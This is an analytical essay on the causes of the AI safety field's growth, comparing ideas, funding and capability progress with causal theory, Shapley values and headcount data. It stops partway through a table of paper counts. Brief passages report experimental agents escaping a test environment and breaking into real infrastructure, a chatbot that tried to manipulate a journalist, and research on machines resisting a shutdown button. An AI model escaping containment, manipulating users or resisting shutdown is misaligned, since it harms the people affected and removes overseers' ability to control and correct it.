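# What made AI safety grow: separating the effects of ideas, money and capability progress

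## The three proposed causes and why they are hard to separate

AI safety is the research, policy and field-building work (recruiting, training and connecting people) aimed at preventing severe or catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). For most of its short history it employed very few people. In a comment on McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a reader who was around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people did AI safety research then. For 2025, McAleese estimates about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs, where one FTE is one person's full-time work), with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The 2015 guess covers only research, so it is better compared with the 600, which is about twenty times as many.

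Explanations of this growth mostly credit ideas, money or capability progress. Ideas are the arguments and writings that present advanced AI as a severe risk, and the communities that spread them. Money is spending on AI safety by philanthropists, governments and companies, and it matters which of them is paying. Capability progress is both improvement in what AI systems can do and people's awareness of that improvement. The definition includes awareness because people outside a laboratory won't worry about a system they haven't heard of.

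### A short chronology

The arguments for AI safety are older than the field. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces them to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at designing machines would design still better ones, setting off an "intelligence explosion". For decades this remained speculation. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It first aimed to build advanced AI, and its staff turned to the dangers only some years later. In 2005 the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to study threats to human survival, including AI. Two communities grew up near these institutes. The "rationalists" formed around Yudkowsky's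 writings on the blog LessWrong, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, began in Oxford around 2009.

In 2012 better hardware let researchers scale up neural networks, an old technique, and the networks soon excelled at recognising images and playing video games. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a machine far cleverer than people could kill them in pursuing almost any goal. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it. The field was still tiny, and according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), nearly all AI safety work in 2014 took place at Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes, which together spent $1.75 million.

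Large gifts followed. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* calls 2015 a turning point. That year Musk gave $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, and helped found OpenAI, then also a non-profit. In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) began a programme on AI risk. Its main backer is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The foundation granted $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and had awarded $330 million in the field by 2023.

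Meanwhile OpenAI and others were building large language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text but can do much else. Dario Amodei, who had led safety work at OpenAI, left to start a rival company, Anthropic. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and within weeks a technology discussed mainly by specialists was widely known. In 2023 Musk and the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Geoffrey Hinton, another eminent AI researcher, resigned from Google and cited his fears about AI. The heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November the British and American governments each announced an institute to test advanced AI. Academic output rose soon afterwards. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of papers at leading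 machine-learning and ethics conferences, places the sharpest change between 2023 and 2024.

By 2026 the field's origins had become a matter of party politics. In July OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into real internet infrastructure. A week later, 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the government to slow automated AI development (Wang, 2026, *INVESTIGATION*). In September senior Trump administration officials began a campaign against effective altruism, attacking it by name (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). The American testing institute has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November PBS News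 reported that the institute's staff had begun answering informally to the White House (*AP sources*, 2026).

### The case for each cause

The argument for ideas starts from the order of events. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had worked out their main arguments before anyone had built a system worth fearing and before the large donors arrived, so the arguments must have persuaded at least some people on their own. Robert Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says he and his colleagues were sceptical when they met these ideas in 2009 but became more concerned the more they read. The donations are also consistent with this explanation, since Musk praised Bostrom's book in 2014 and made his gift in 2015. AI Impacts dates the field's growth from the book's publication. Researchers also still use early terms such as "alignment" (whether a system acts on the values of the people it serves) and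 "corrigibility" (whether those people can correct it). The philosopher Émile P. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, two of the field's sharpest critics, also give ideas the leading role, though they think the ideas harmful. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for a family of overlapping philosophies that runs from transhumanism to effective altruism and its offshoot longtermism. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) presents AI safety as having grown out of that family.

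David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the loudest case for money as the cause in November 2025. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and relied on the work of the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt. Weiss-Blatt has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to AI development. She traces much of their funding, more than $1 billion in all, to a small circle of donors that includes Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She concludes that the movement is "top down". The argument for money is stronger without the suggestion of a conspiracy. Few people can work full time on a problem for long unless somebody pays them, and for years very few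 funders would. Open Philanthropy's grants paid for fellowships, conferences, academic research and new organisations, and Campos and Schiff, who are not opponents of the field, say the importance of that money is hard to overstate. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, written by people inside the movement, says that interest in language models explains some of the growth, but that the field probably would not have grown nearly as much without active recruitment and training.

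This argument is much stronger for the number of jobs than for public opinion, which was Sacks's real subject. As evidence of propaganda, he cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. But the two countries differ in many ways besides American philanthropy. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not really the fears the billionaires paid to spread. The money explanation also has a left-wing form. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite took up the movement because it justified their wealth. In this version, the quality of the movement's arguments hardly matters.

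Those who credit capability progress can point out that ideas and money achieved little without it. Good's argument was almost fifty years old, and MIRI had existed for fourteen years, when the whole field was still spending less than $2 million a year. Campos and Schiff give considerable weight to donors, but they attribute the move "from niche to mainstream" to ChatGPT and the systems released around it. Hinton did not need a grant or discussion group to form a view of neural networks, because he had spent his career building them. Members of Congress now also cite what AI systems can do. Two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the escape of the agents, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act and said the danger was "no longer theoretical".

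Lieu's bill also fits all three explanations. Lieu credits the incident, which fits the capability explanation. Wang points out that Anthropic ranks second among the contributors to Lieu's campaign committee, which fits the money explanation. The ideas explanation fits because kill switches are an old concern of the field. Years earlier, Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI had analysed a machine with a shutdown button and found no simple way of setting its goals so that it would neither resist the button nor try to get it pressed. The date of the bill fits Lieu's own account best, but contributions may still have made him readier to act, and earlier writing may have made a kill switch the natural thing to propose.

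### A diagram of the links

In the explanations above, ideas, money and capability progress are each a direct cause of the field's growth. Each of the three also affects the other two, so measuring three separate effects is not enough.

Capability progress can make AI safety grow directly, as when a student sees a language model write a competent essay and decides to work on safety. It can also increase funding, as when a donor sees the same essay and doubles a grant. Spending and staff will then rise in the same years, and a chart of the two will look the same whether or not the grants changed anyone's career. If they didn't, capability progress is a confounder, a common cause that may make the grants seem to have produced the staff. If the larger grant paid the student's salary, money is a mediator, a step through which capability progress has its effect, and it would be wrong to dismiss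 it.

Ideas affect the field partly by changing how people interpret capability progress. In early 2023 a *New York Times* journalist described a chatbot that tried to persuade him to leave his wife. A reader could take this as a product defect or a joke, but someone who had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* would more likely take it as an early sign that developers cannot control what they build. If so, the event would have done little for the field without the book, which would itself have had much less influence without such events. Burden et al. similarly credit *Superintelligence* and the success of neural networks together with drawing talent and funding after 2014. Capability progress also changed the ideas. Once researchers could see roughly what advanced AI might look like, much of their work moved from theory to experiment.

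Funding also helps spread ideas. Open Philanthropy supported MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and donors have funded online courses on AI risk and the forums where researchers post their work. BlueDot Impact, which runs such courses, has reached more than 7,000 people, according to 80,000 Hours. Even if an article changed a researcher's mind, they may have read it in a course that a donor paid for.

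The AI safety community's ideas and money also contributed to capability progress, though how much is disputed. Campos and Schiff report that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, to Peter Thiel, MIRI's lead donor, who became the company's first investor. People worried about AI also helped to found OpenAI, and later Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI has become a standard example in the dispute. Critics within the field argue that it sped up the capability progress the funder feared. Campos and Schiff credit Moskovitz with the reply that OpenAI would otherwise have raised the money elsewhere or a little sooner, and that the grant may have bought some say over its approach to safety. Neither side can observe what would have happened if Open Philanthropy had refused. Some organisations have acted on the worry that their work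 speeds up AI. Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit that supports the rationalist and AI safety communities, shut down a core programme partly for this reason.

The last arrow runs from capability progress to money through wealth, and it doesn't depend on persuading anyone. Better models make AI companies valuable, and some of the people who own the shares care about safety. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes the field's next large round of funding as dependent on AI companies' stock-market listings. Anthropic's history involves all three causes. People with safety ideas founded it, its models are among the strongest in the world, and the wealth those models created may soon pay for more safety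 research. The resulting jobs could reasonably be credited to the donors, the models or the founders' convictions, but adding the three credits together would count the same jobs three times.

### Why people worry and whether they are right

Why people came to worry about advanced AI is a separate question from whether the worry is correct, but the public argument often confuses the two. Sacks treats the source of the funding as a reason to discount the danger. Adelstein was right to reply to Roytburg that the agreement of some wealthy people that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". Judging a belief true or false by where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. Residents of a town may know that their river floods only because an insurance company paid for leaflets, but the leaflets have no effect on the river. Sacks could therefore be right about who paid even if the danger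 is real, and Lieu could be wrong about why Congress took notice even if he is right about the danger.

When someone cites the number of believers as evidence, it matters why those people believe. If funders mostly hire people who already accept the risk, a field of 1,100 people reflects the size of the grants and gives an outsider little evidence about AI. Hinton's resignation is stronger evidence because he left a senior post at an AI company to say what he thought, though eminent scientists can be mistaken too. Beliefs produced by capability progress can also be wrong, because people read too much or too little into impressive demonstrations. A frightening chatbot may show how well a system imitates drama without showing much about what a more powerful system would do.

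## What it means to call something a cause of the field's growth

People who disagree about whether donors, arguments or ChatGPT made AI safety grow often agree about most of the events. Part of their disagreement is about what "cause" means. A cause can be something the growth could not have happened without, one of several factors that contributed to it, or the factor that accounts for the largest share of it. Philosophers and statisticians have defined each of these meanings precisely, and the definitions sometimes lead to opposite answers about the same events.

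### What would have happened without it

In 1748 the philosopher David Hume wrote that when one thing causes another, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". The philosopher David Lewis built a theory on this remark in *Causation* (1973). In his theory, one event depends causally on another if the first would not have occurred without the second. Claims about what would have happened if something had been different are called counterfactuals. Lewis judges them by imagining a world that lacks the event but otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual one. Usually this means keeping history the same until just before the event and changing it only there.

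How much a cause seems to have mattered to AI safety's growth depends on how big a change to history one imagines. If OpenAI had decided at the last moment not to release ChatGPT in November 2022, the underlying models would still have existed, OpenAI's rivals would still have been working on their own, and some company might have released a similar chatbot within months. The field in 2025 might then have been only a little smaller. If neural networks had stopped improving in 2012, which is a much larger change, the field in 2025 would probably have looked very different. So it could be true both that ChatGPT mattered little and that capability progress mattered enormously.

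Lewis also distinguishes causes from their idle by-products, which he calls epiphenomena. Air pressure determines a barometer's reading, but if the barometer had shown a higher figure, the sensible conclusion would be that it was faulty, not that the pressure was higher. Grants may be like the reading if capability progress drives both grants and hiring. If the new staff would still have arrived had a foundation's board voted against the larger grants, the grants did not cause the hiring.

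His full definition of causation is a little wider than dependence. One event causes another if a chain of dependence links them, even if the second would have happened anyway. Suppose a student applies to two funds for a stipend to spend a year studying AI safety. The first fund approves her application on Monday, the second then drops it, and on Friday the first fund pays her. If the first fund had refused, the second would have paid, so her year of study does not depend on Monday's approval. But Friday's payment depended on the approval, and the year of study depended on the payment, because the second fund had dropped her application by then. The first fund is therefore a cause of her year of study. The second is only a preempted cause, meaning that it would have funded her if the first had not.

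A fund can truthfully report that it paid for the start of someone's career in AI safety even if it added nobody to the field, because that person would have entered anyway. Showing that the fund made the field larger requires an estimate of how many of the people it supported would have entered without its money, not just a list of their names.

### Parts of a sufficient condition

In *Causes and Conditions*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965) describes a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could also have started one. It was not sufficient either, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. But it was sufficient together with those other conditions, which would not have produced a fire without it. Mackie calls such a cause an INUS condition: an insufficient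 but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In 1974 he replaced "necessary" with "non-redundant", a wording that Strevens (2007) discusses in *Mackie Remixed*. "Non-redundant" is better, since some other part might have had the same effect.

Mackie writes the general form as "AX or Y". If A is the release of ChatGPT and the outcome is a doubling of the number of AI safety researchers within three years, then X is everything else the doubling needed, perhaps arguments that led people to see the chatbot as a warning, organisations able to hire those people, and donors willing to pay. Y covers all other routes to the same result, such as a serious accident or a large government research programme. To say that ChatGPT caused the doubling is to claim that A and X were both present and together were enough, that X alone was not enough, and that no route in Y was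 complete.

One person may credit the donors with the growth and treat ChatGPT as a background condition, while another does the reverse. The two claims are compatible, just as a spark and dry straw can both be causes of one fire. Mackie points out that people can make such claims, and have good evidence for them, without being able to list the other conditions the cause needed or the other ways the effect could have come about. An economist who says that restricting credit causes unemployment does not mean that it always does, or that nothing else can. Claims such as "money caused the growth" are therefore fairly easy to support, but supporting one does very little to refute a claim about ideas or capability progress.

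Mackie's analysis suits an event that either happens or doesn't, such as a house fire, better than a quantity such as the size of a field, and Mackie mostly sets aside relations between quantities. His analysis also doesn't rank the parts of a cause. Lewis doesn't rank them either, and he says he has nothing to say about how people single out "the" cause of an event, which he calls "invidious discrimination".

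Both theories have trouble with overdetermination, where two complete sets of conditions are present at once. Mackie's example is a barn full of straw that lightning strikes just as a tramp drops a burning cigarette into it. In AI safety, a student might have read *Superintelligence* and tried ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, when either alone would have persuaded her to change career. Neither made a difference, since the other would have been enough, yet she changed her mind for a reason. Lewis sets such cases aside because he lacks firm opinions about them. Mackie thinks the ordinary concept of a cause does not settle them, though he allows that "the lightning or the cigarette" was necessary. By 2023 a person could encounter the worry about AI in a newspaper, an open letter, a government announcement or a conversation with a chatbot, so overdetermined conversions may have been common.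 If so, removing one influence at a time would make each appear to have had very little effect.

### The field's existence, size and character

Causal claims usually involve an unstated comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of Suzy, who steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. Stealing the cake made her ill compared with leaving the shop empty-handed, but not compared with paying for the cake. Mackie makes a similar point with what he calls the causal field, the range of cases within which a cause must distinguish those where the effect occurs from those where it does not. Radiation may explain why a man has skin cancer now when he did not before, but it cannot explain why he has it and his equally exposed colleagues do not.

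Good's argument and Bostrom's book are poor explanations for why AI safety grew faster after 2022 than before, since both were available throughout. ChatGPT is a much better one. But access to chatbots doesn't explain why only some universities acquired AI safety groups, since students at all of them could use the same ones. Local organisers and their funders are a better explanation for that difference. These answers are compatible because they address different questions. Much of the dispute about the field's growth becomes clearer when the causes of its existence, size and character are considered separately.

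Ideas look most important when the question is whether the field would exist at all, but that is partly a result of how the field is defined. If AI safety is work aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced AI, nobody can do it without some belief that such harm is possible. Lewis's theory requires a cause and its effect to be distinct events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who writes "Larry". They would not have written it without writing "rr", but writing "rr" did not cause it. Similarly, it is close to true by definition that AI safety would not exist without the idea that AI is dangerous. That it would not exist without Yudkowsky and Bostrom is a causal claim and much less certain, because researchers might have reached similar conclusions on their own once they had powerful systems.

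The field's size is measured at a particular date, so it matters whether a cause added people or only brought them in sooner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from Jonathan Bennett in which December rain delays a forest fire from January to February. Most people would say that the rain caused the delay but not the fire. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they count cases of disease. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* explains that Greenland and Robins distinguish excess cases, which would not have occurred without an exposure, from etiologic cases, in which the exposure played a part in producing the disease. If a fellowship in 2023 recruits someone who would otherwise have joined in 2026, it helps to produce a researcher, and it adds one to the headcount for 2025 but nothing to the headcount for 2027.

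The field's character includes the problems its members choose, their vocabulary, and whether they work in universities, companies or non-profits. Lewis's later theory of causation covers influence on whether, when and how an event occurs, and character is a matter of how. Early writings could have greatly influenced the field's character even if they had almost no effect on today's headcount. If university engineers, alarmed by the chatbots of 2023, had built the field from nothing, it might have reached a similar size but spent far more of its effort on reliability and far less on corrigibility. Donors can also shape the field without enlarging it, for instance by paying for policy fellowships that draw people away from technical research. So if researchers still use the concepts of 2014, that is good evidence that early writings shaped the field's character but weak evidence that they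 made it larger.

### Confounders and mediators in a worked example

Suppose, then, that the question is about size, and that an analyst has figures for capability progress, money and recruits over many periods. A small model, in which every unit and number is invented, shows what the analyst can and cannot learn. Let C be capability progress in each period, measured as a deviation from its average and scaled so that its variance (a measure of how widely it spreads around that average) is 1. Donors respond to capability progress one for one, apart from fluctuations of their own with variance 0.25. Recruits respond strongly to capability progress and weakly to money:

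M = C + donors' own fluctuations

R = 2C + 0.5M + other influences

The donors' fluctuations and the other influences are unrelated to each other and to C. By construction, one extra unit of money brings in half a unit of recruits.

An analyst who ignores capability progress and fits a straight line to recruits against money gets a slope equal to their covariance (how far they move together) divided by the variance of money. The variance of money is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The covariance is 2 × 1 from capability progress plus 0.5 × 1.25 from money itself, or 2.625 in total. The slope is therefore 2.625 / 1.25 = 2.1, so a donor who relied on it would expect 2.1 units of recruits from an extra unit of money but get 0.5. The extra 1.6 arises because periods with one more unit of money have on average 0.8 more units of capability progress, and each unit of capability progress brings two units of recruits.

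Capability progress is a confounder here. Comparing only periods in which it was the same removes the confounding, and the slope on money falls to the correct 0.5. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) gives this as its simplest case of a good control.

But the same step gives a wrong answer about capability progress. Its total effect on recruits is 2.5, with 2 coming directly and 0.5 through donors. Because money is partly a mediator, holding it fixed lowers the estimate to 2, which is the effect capability progress would have if donors were prevented from reacting to it. Cinelli and colleagues class this as a bad control because it blocks part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. An equation containing both variables therefore has a coefficient of 2 for capability and 0.5 for money. It would be a mistake to read these as "80% capability, 20% money",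 because the 0.5 is money's full effect and the 2 is only part of capability's.

In the same model, donors' own fluctuations produce only about 1% of the variation in recruits explained by money and capability progress together. An analyst could therefore report that independent giving hardly mattered. That would be accurate about the variation, but it would mislead readers about the grants, since each unit of money still brings in half a unit of recruits. The effect of money is also hard to estimate, because only a fifth of the variance in money (0.25 out of 1.25) is independent of capability progress, and the whole estimate rests on that fifth. If the donors' fluctuations had a variance of 0.01, the naive slope would be about 2.48, and so little independent variation would remain that a dozen yearly totals would not be enough to separate the two effects.

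The real history is more complicated than this model because money can also affect capability progress. If a grant in 2017 helped OpenAI build better models, then the capability progress of 2021 is a mediator for that grant and a confounder for the grants of 2021. Holding it fixed corrects the estimate for the later grants but removes part of the earlier grant's effect. Choosing whom to study can also create a false pattern. Cinelli and colleagues warn against controlling for anything that results from the outcome, and studying only people who already work in AI safety is close to doing that. Everyone in that group who wasn't recruited by a course must have joined some other way, so courses and chatbots may look like alternatives even if they are unrelated in the wider population.

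The model's effects simply add, so a unit of money has the same effect whatever AI can do. This was probably not true historically. Judea Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, shows what can happen when effects don't add, with the example of a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, which works for that patient only with aspirin. The same could be true in AI safety. Suppose a group of students will join the field only if a striking advance worries them and a paid position is open, and donors open positions only after such an advance. The advance happens, the donors open the positions, and all the students join.

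Pearl's measures of direct and indirect effects are meaningful here, but none of them gives the portion of this effect that went through money, because the students needed both the worry and the posts to join. The natural direct effect is what the advance would do if posts stayed at the level they would have had without it. That level is zero, so nobody joins and the direct effect is zero. The natural indirect effect is what would happen if donors opened the posts as though the advance had occurred, but it had not. Nobody is worried, so nobody joins and the indirect effect is also zero. Yet the total effect is the whole group. Pearl's alternative measure, the controlled direct effect, is calculated with the posts open throughout, which attributes the whole group to the advance.

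### Shares when the causes need each other

The size of an invented field under every combination of the three causes makes the problem easier to see.

| Causes present | People in the field (invented) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Ideas | 100 |
| Money | 0 |
| Capability | 100 |
| Ideas and money | 300 |
| Ideas and capability | 500 |
| Money and capability | 200 |
| All three | 1,100 |

Money alone has no effect, because nobody has a reason to spend it on AI safety. It adds 200 people to the field when the ideas are already present, and 600 when both the ideas and capability progress are. The causes interact, meaning that the effect of each depends on which others are present.

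The but-for share of a cause is the part of the outcome that would be missing if that cause were absent and the others stayed. Without ideas the field would have 200 people instead of 1,100, so the but-for share of ideas is 900. Without money it would have 500 people, and without capability progress 300, so their shares are 600 and 800. The shares add up to 2,300, more than twice the size of the field, because a job that needed all three causes is counted three times.

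The arithmetic is correct, and epidemiologists regularly get the same result. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, a Canadian study, notes that the fractions of a disease attributable to its various risk factors can add up to more than 100%. Some heart disease arises from smoking, inactivity and poor diet together, and preventing any one of them might have prevented the disease. The shares can also add up to less than 100%. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, so each has a but-for share of zero. Nuño Sempere (2019) uses this example in *Shapley values* to argue that but-for shares are a poor measure of anybody's contribution. He also imagines ten people who each publish a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, when the first copy does all the harm. None of the ten makes a difference, because the other nine would have published it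 anyway.

Sempere, who writes for an effective altruist audience, prefers the Shapley value. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to work out what each player in a cooperative game could expect to receive. Here, it is the average number of people a cause adds across every order in which the causes could be added. If ideas come first, then money, then capability, they add 100, 200 and 800 people. If ideas come first, then capability, then money, they add 100, 400 and 600. Across the six possible orders, ideas add 100, 100, 300, 900, 400 and 900, an average of 450. The same procedure gives money 250 and capability 400.

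For any number of causes n, the formula is

value of cause i = sum over S of [(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

where S is any group of causes that includes i, s is the number of causes in the group, and v is the size of the field with just that group present. As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* explains, this is the only rule that satisfies Shapley's conditions. The shares must add up to the whole, relabelling the players must not change what each receives, and the values for two games added together must be the sum of the values for each.

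| Cause | Added on its own | But-for share | Added in the order ideas, money, capability | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 100 | 900 | 100 | 450 |
| Money | 0 | 600 | 200 | 250 |
| Capability | 100 | 800 | 800 | 400 |
| Sum | 200 | 2,300 | 1,100 | 1,100 |

The sentence "most of the growth was due to X" has no single meaning until somebody says which quantity "due to" refers to. By but-for shares, it is true of ideas (82%), capability (73%) and money (55%). By Shapley values, it is false of all three, though ideas have a slightly larger share than the others. Another method is to credit each cause with what it added when it arrived. By that method, capability is the main cause if the order was ideas, money, capability, but money is the main cause if capability came before money. People using different methods could agree on every entry in the table and still name different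 main causes.

The difficulty arises only when causes interact. If ideas, money and capability each added a fixed number of people regardless of the others, all four columns would match.

### Does the Shapley value measure causation or credit?

The Shapley value is attractive here because it gives each cause one share and the shares add up. The obvious objection is that it answers a question about credit rather than causation. Shapley was thinking of players who divide a pay-off, and Sergiu Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects in a game. Capability progress is not a player, since it cannot leave a coalition and has no interest in its share. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, an essay that defends Shapley values, introduces them as the answer to who "should get credit for what gets done".

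The objection is partly wrong, because every number in the average is a counterfactual difference between two rows of the table. The inputs are therefore causal, even if the method of averaging them comes from game theory. A different table would give different Shapley values, and a cause that made no difference in any combination would get a value of zero.

The averaging is harder to defend as a causal claim. The same table can be described by grouping people according to the causes they needed. Ideas alone account for 100 people and capability alone for 100. Ideas and money together bring in a further 200 that neither would bring in separately, ideas and capability a further 300, and money and capability a further 100. The remaining 300 need all three. The Shapley value divides each group equally among the causes it needed. For ideas this gives 100, plus half of 200, plus half of 300, plus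 a third of 300, which is 450. Equal division is a reasonable convention for sharing credit, but no experiment could show that it was right or wrong, because if 300 people would have stayed away unless all three causes were present, there is no fact about which 100 of them money brought in.

No intervention removes 450 people either. Removing ideas shrinks the field by 900 people, and removing both ideas and money shrinks it by 1,000, although the Shapley values of ideas and money add up to 700.

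The shares also depend on how many causes the analyst names. Suppose the analyst splits capability progress into better AI systems and people's awareness of them, neither of which has any effect without the other. The invented field is unchanged, and removing either half still makes it 800 people smaller. But the Shapley value of ideas falls from 450 to 375, money falls to about 208, and the two halves of capability together get about 517, which puts capability ahead of ideas. An analyst who favors ideas could instead split them into arguments and the communities that spread them, which raises their combined share to about 583. In a similar example from Sempere, a charity's reminders persuade 500,000 more people to get vaccinated. The charity gets credit for half of them if the government counts as one participant, and for about 45,000 if the government counts as ten agencies that were all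 necessary.

Shapley values do better on Sempere's main concern, how people who can coordinate should choose. He imagines Alice and Bob, who have $1,000 each. Together they could fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units of good, or each could fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. If both count but-for impact, each expects 15 from the joint project and 10 from a separate one, so they choose the joint project and the world gets 15 units instead of 20. If they count Shapley values, each gets credit for only 7.5 from the joint project, so they fund the separate projects. Two foundations deciding how to fund AI safety could face the same choice.

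A foundation cannot make such an arrangement with capability progress. If ideas and capability are already in place in the invented field, a donor deciding whether to provide the money should expect 600 more people, not 250. Defenders of Shapley values can accept this by treating whatever is already settled as background. When only one decision is left open, the Shapley value equals the but-for share, as Sempere himself observes, so the special rule makes no difference.

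For a question about the past, there is a case for not splitting the credit for a combination among its causes. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes a similar approach for epidemiology, in which classes of "causal pies" (sets of factors that together suffice for a disease) get weights that sum to exactly 100%. In the invented field, 900 of the 1,100 people needed at least two causes, and the other 200 would have been there with a single cause. This answer doesn't identify the most important cause, and it requires all eight rows of the table, of which actual history provides very few. The years before 2012 come fairly close to ideas with little money and little capability progress, and the years since 2022 have had all three. Nobody has observed the field with plenty of money and capable AI but without the early arguments.

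## What counts of people, papers and money show

Nobody can observe how AI safety would have grown without one of its causes, but several people have counted the field's staff, papers and grants year by year. The timing of changes in these counts could favour one explanation. A rise in papers a few years after a rise in grants would fit the money explanation, and a sudden rise after a famous advance in AI would fit the capability explanation. But each count depends on what its compiler included, and those choices affect both when the field appears to have grown and by how much.

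### People

For *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), McAleese listed organisations that work on AI safety and estimated the staff of each from team pages, publications, LinkedIn and conversations with employees. The total was 363 people, with a range of 140 to 761. McAleese rounded it to 400, of whom 300 did technical research. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, also by McAleese, used a similar method with longer lists of organisations and reached about 1,100. On these figures the field grew by about 40% a year. Technical staff doubled, while staff in policy, governance and advocacy grew fivefold.

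Some of that fivefold growth comes from the 2025 list covering more kinds of work. The 2022 count covered only work meant to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster. The 2025 list also includes organisations that study AI's effects on society more widely, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute. Ten organisations on the 2025 non-technical list existed before 2022 but do not appear in the earlier count, and they account for 107 of the 489 people listed. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, went from 4 people to 25, though a member of its staff guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned very advanced AI.

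Some of the growth is certainly real. The British AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the American testing institute did not exist in 2022. Together they account for 135 people on the 2025 lists, nearly a fifth of the apparent increase, and governments pay all of them.

The lists also miss people. They mostly cover organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety, so a university researcher who spends half her time on it may not appear. McAleese estimated company teams partly from their published work, which gave 40 technical staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One reader replied that DeepMind's team had more than 40. Trainees are mostly missing, although research fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete them in 2026. The uncertainty is large enough to affect the estimated growth rate. 80,000 Hours put the 2022 figure at 300 with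 a range of 100 to 1,500, which includes McAleese's estimate for 2025.

The yearly curve is even less reliable than the totals, because McAleese did not have staff numbers for most past years. The 2025 analysis assumes that each organisation has had its present staff since it opened. The curve therefore includes all 40 of Anthropic's researchers in 2021, although McAleese's own estimate for 2022 was 15, and 30 at DeepMind in 2010. Some of the rapid rise in technical staff that the curve shows from around 2020 is hiring that took place after ChatGPT's release, so its timing is not good evidence that ChatGPT mattered little. The 2022 analysis assumed instead that each organisation had grown steadily from zero, which gave growth of 28% a year, compared with 21% in the 2025 analysis.

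The counts probably also contain an opposite error. Only three organisations on the technical list have closed, all in 2024. Small groups that closed in the 2010s may be missing because they left no website, which would make the early field look smaller than it was.

Estimates made at the time are rougher but don't need any such assumption. McAleese's 2022 post collects several. A Vox article put the number of full-time technical researchers at about 50 in 2020, and a presentation put it below 100 in 2021. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said in 2022 that the number had grown from about 30 in 2017 to about 100. If Todd was right, technical staff more than tripled in the five years before ChatGPT, growing about 27% a year. McAleese's own figures, 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025, imply growth of about 26% a year. The two rates use different definitions, so they may be close only by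 chance. Still, ChatGPT cannot have started the growth, and these headcounts show no obvious acceleration in technical hiring after it.

### Papers

The number of papers did accelerate. Three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and mid-2026. A language model sorted them all by title and abstract into five classes, one of them AI safety, meaning work on advanced systems and on the risk that they act against people's intentions. Work on fairness, factual accuracy and the general reliability of AI went into other classes.

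| Year | Safety papers | All papers accepted | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
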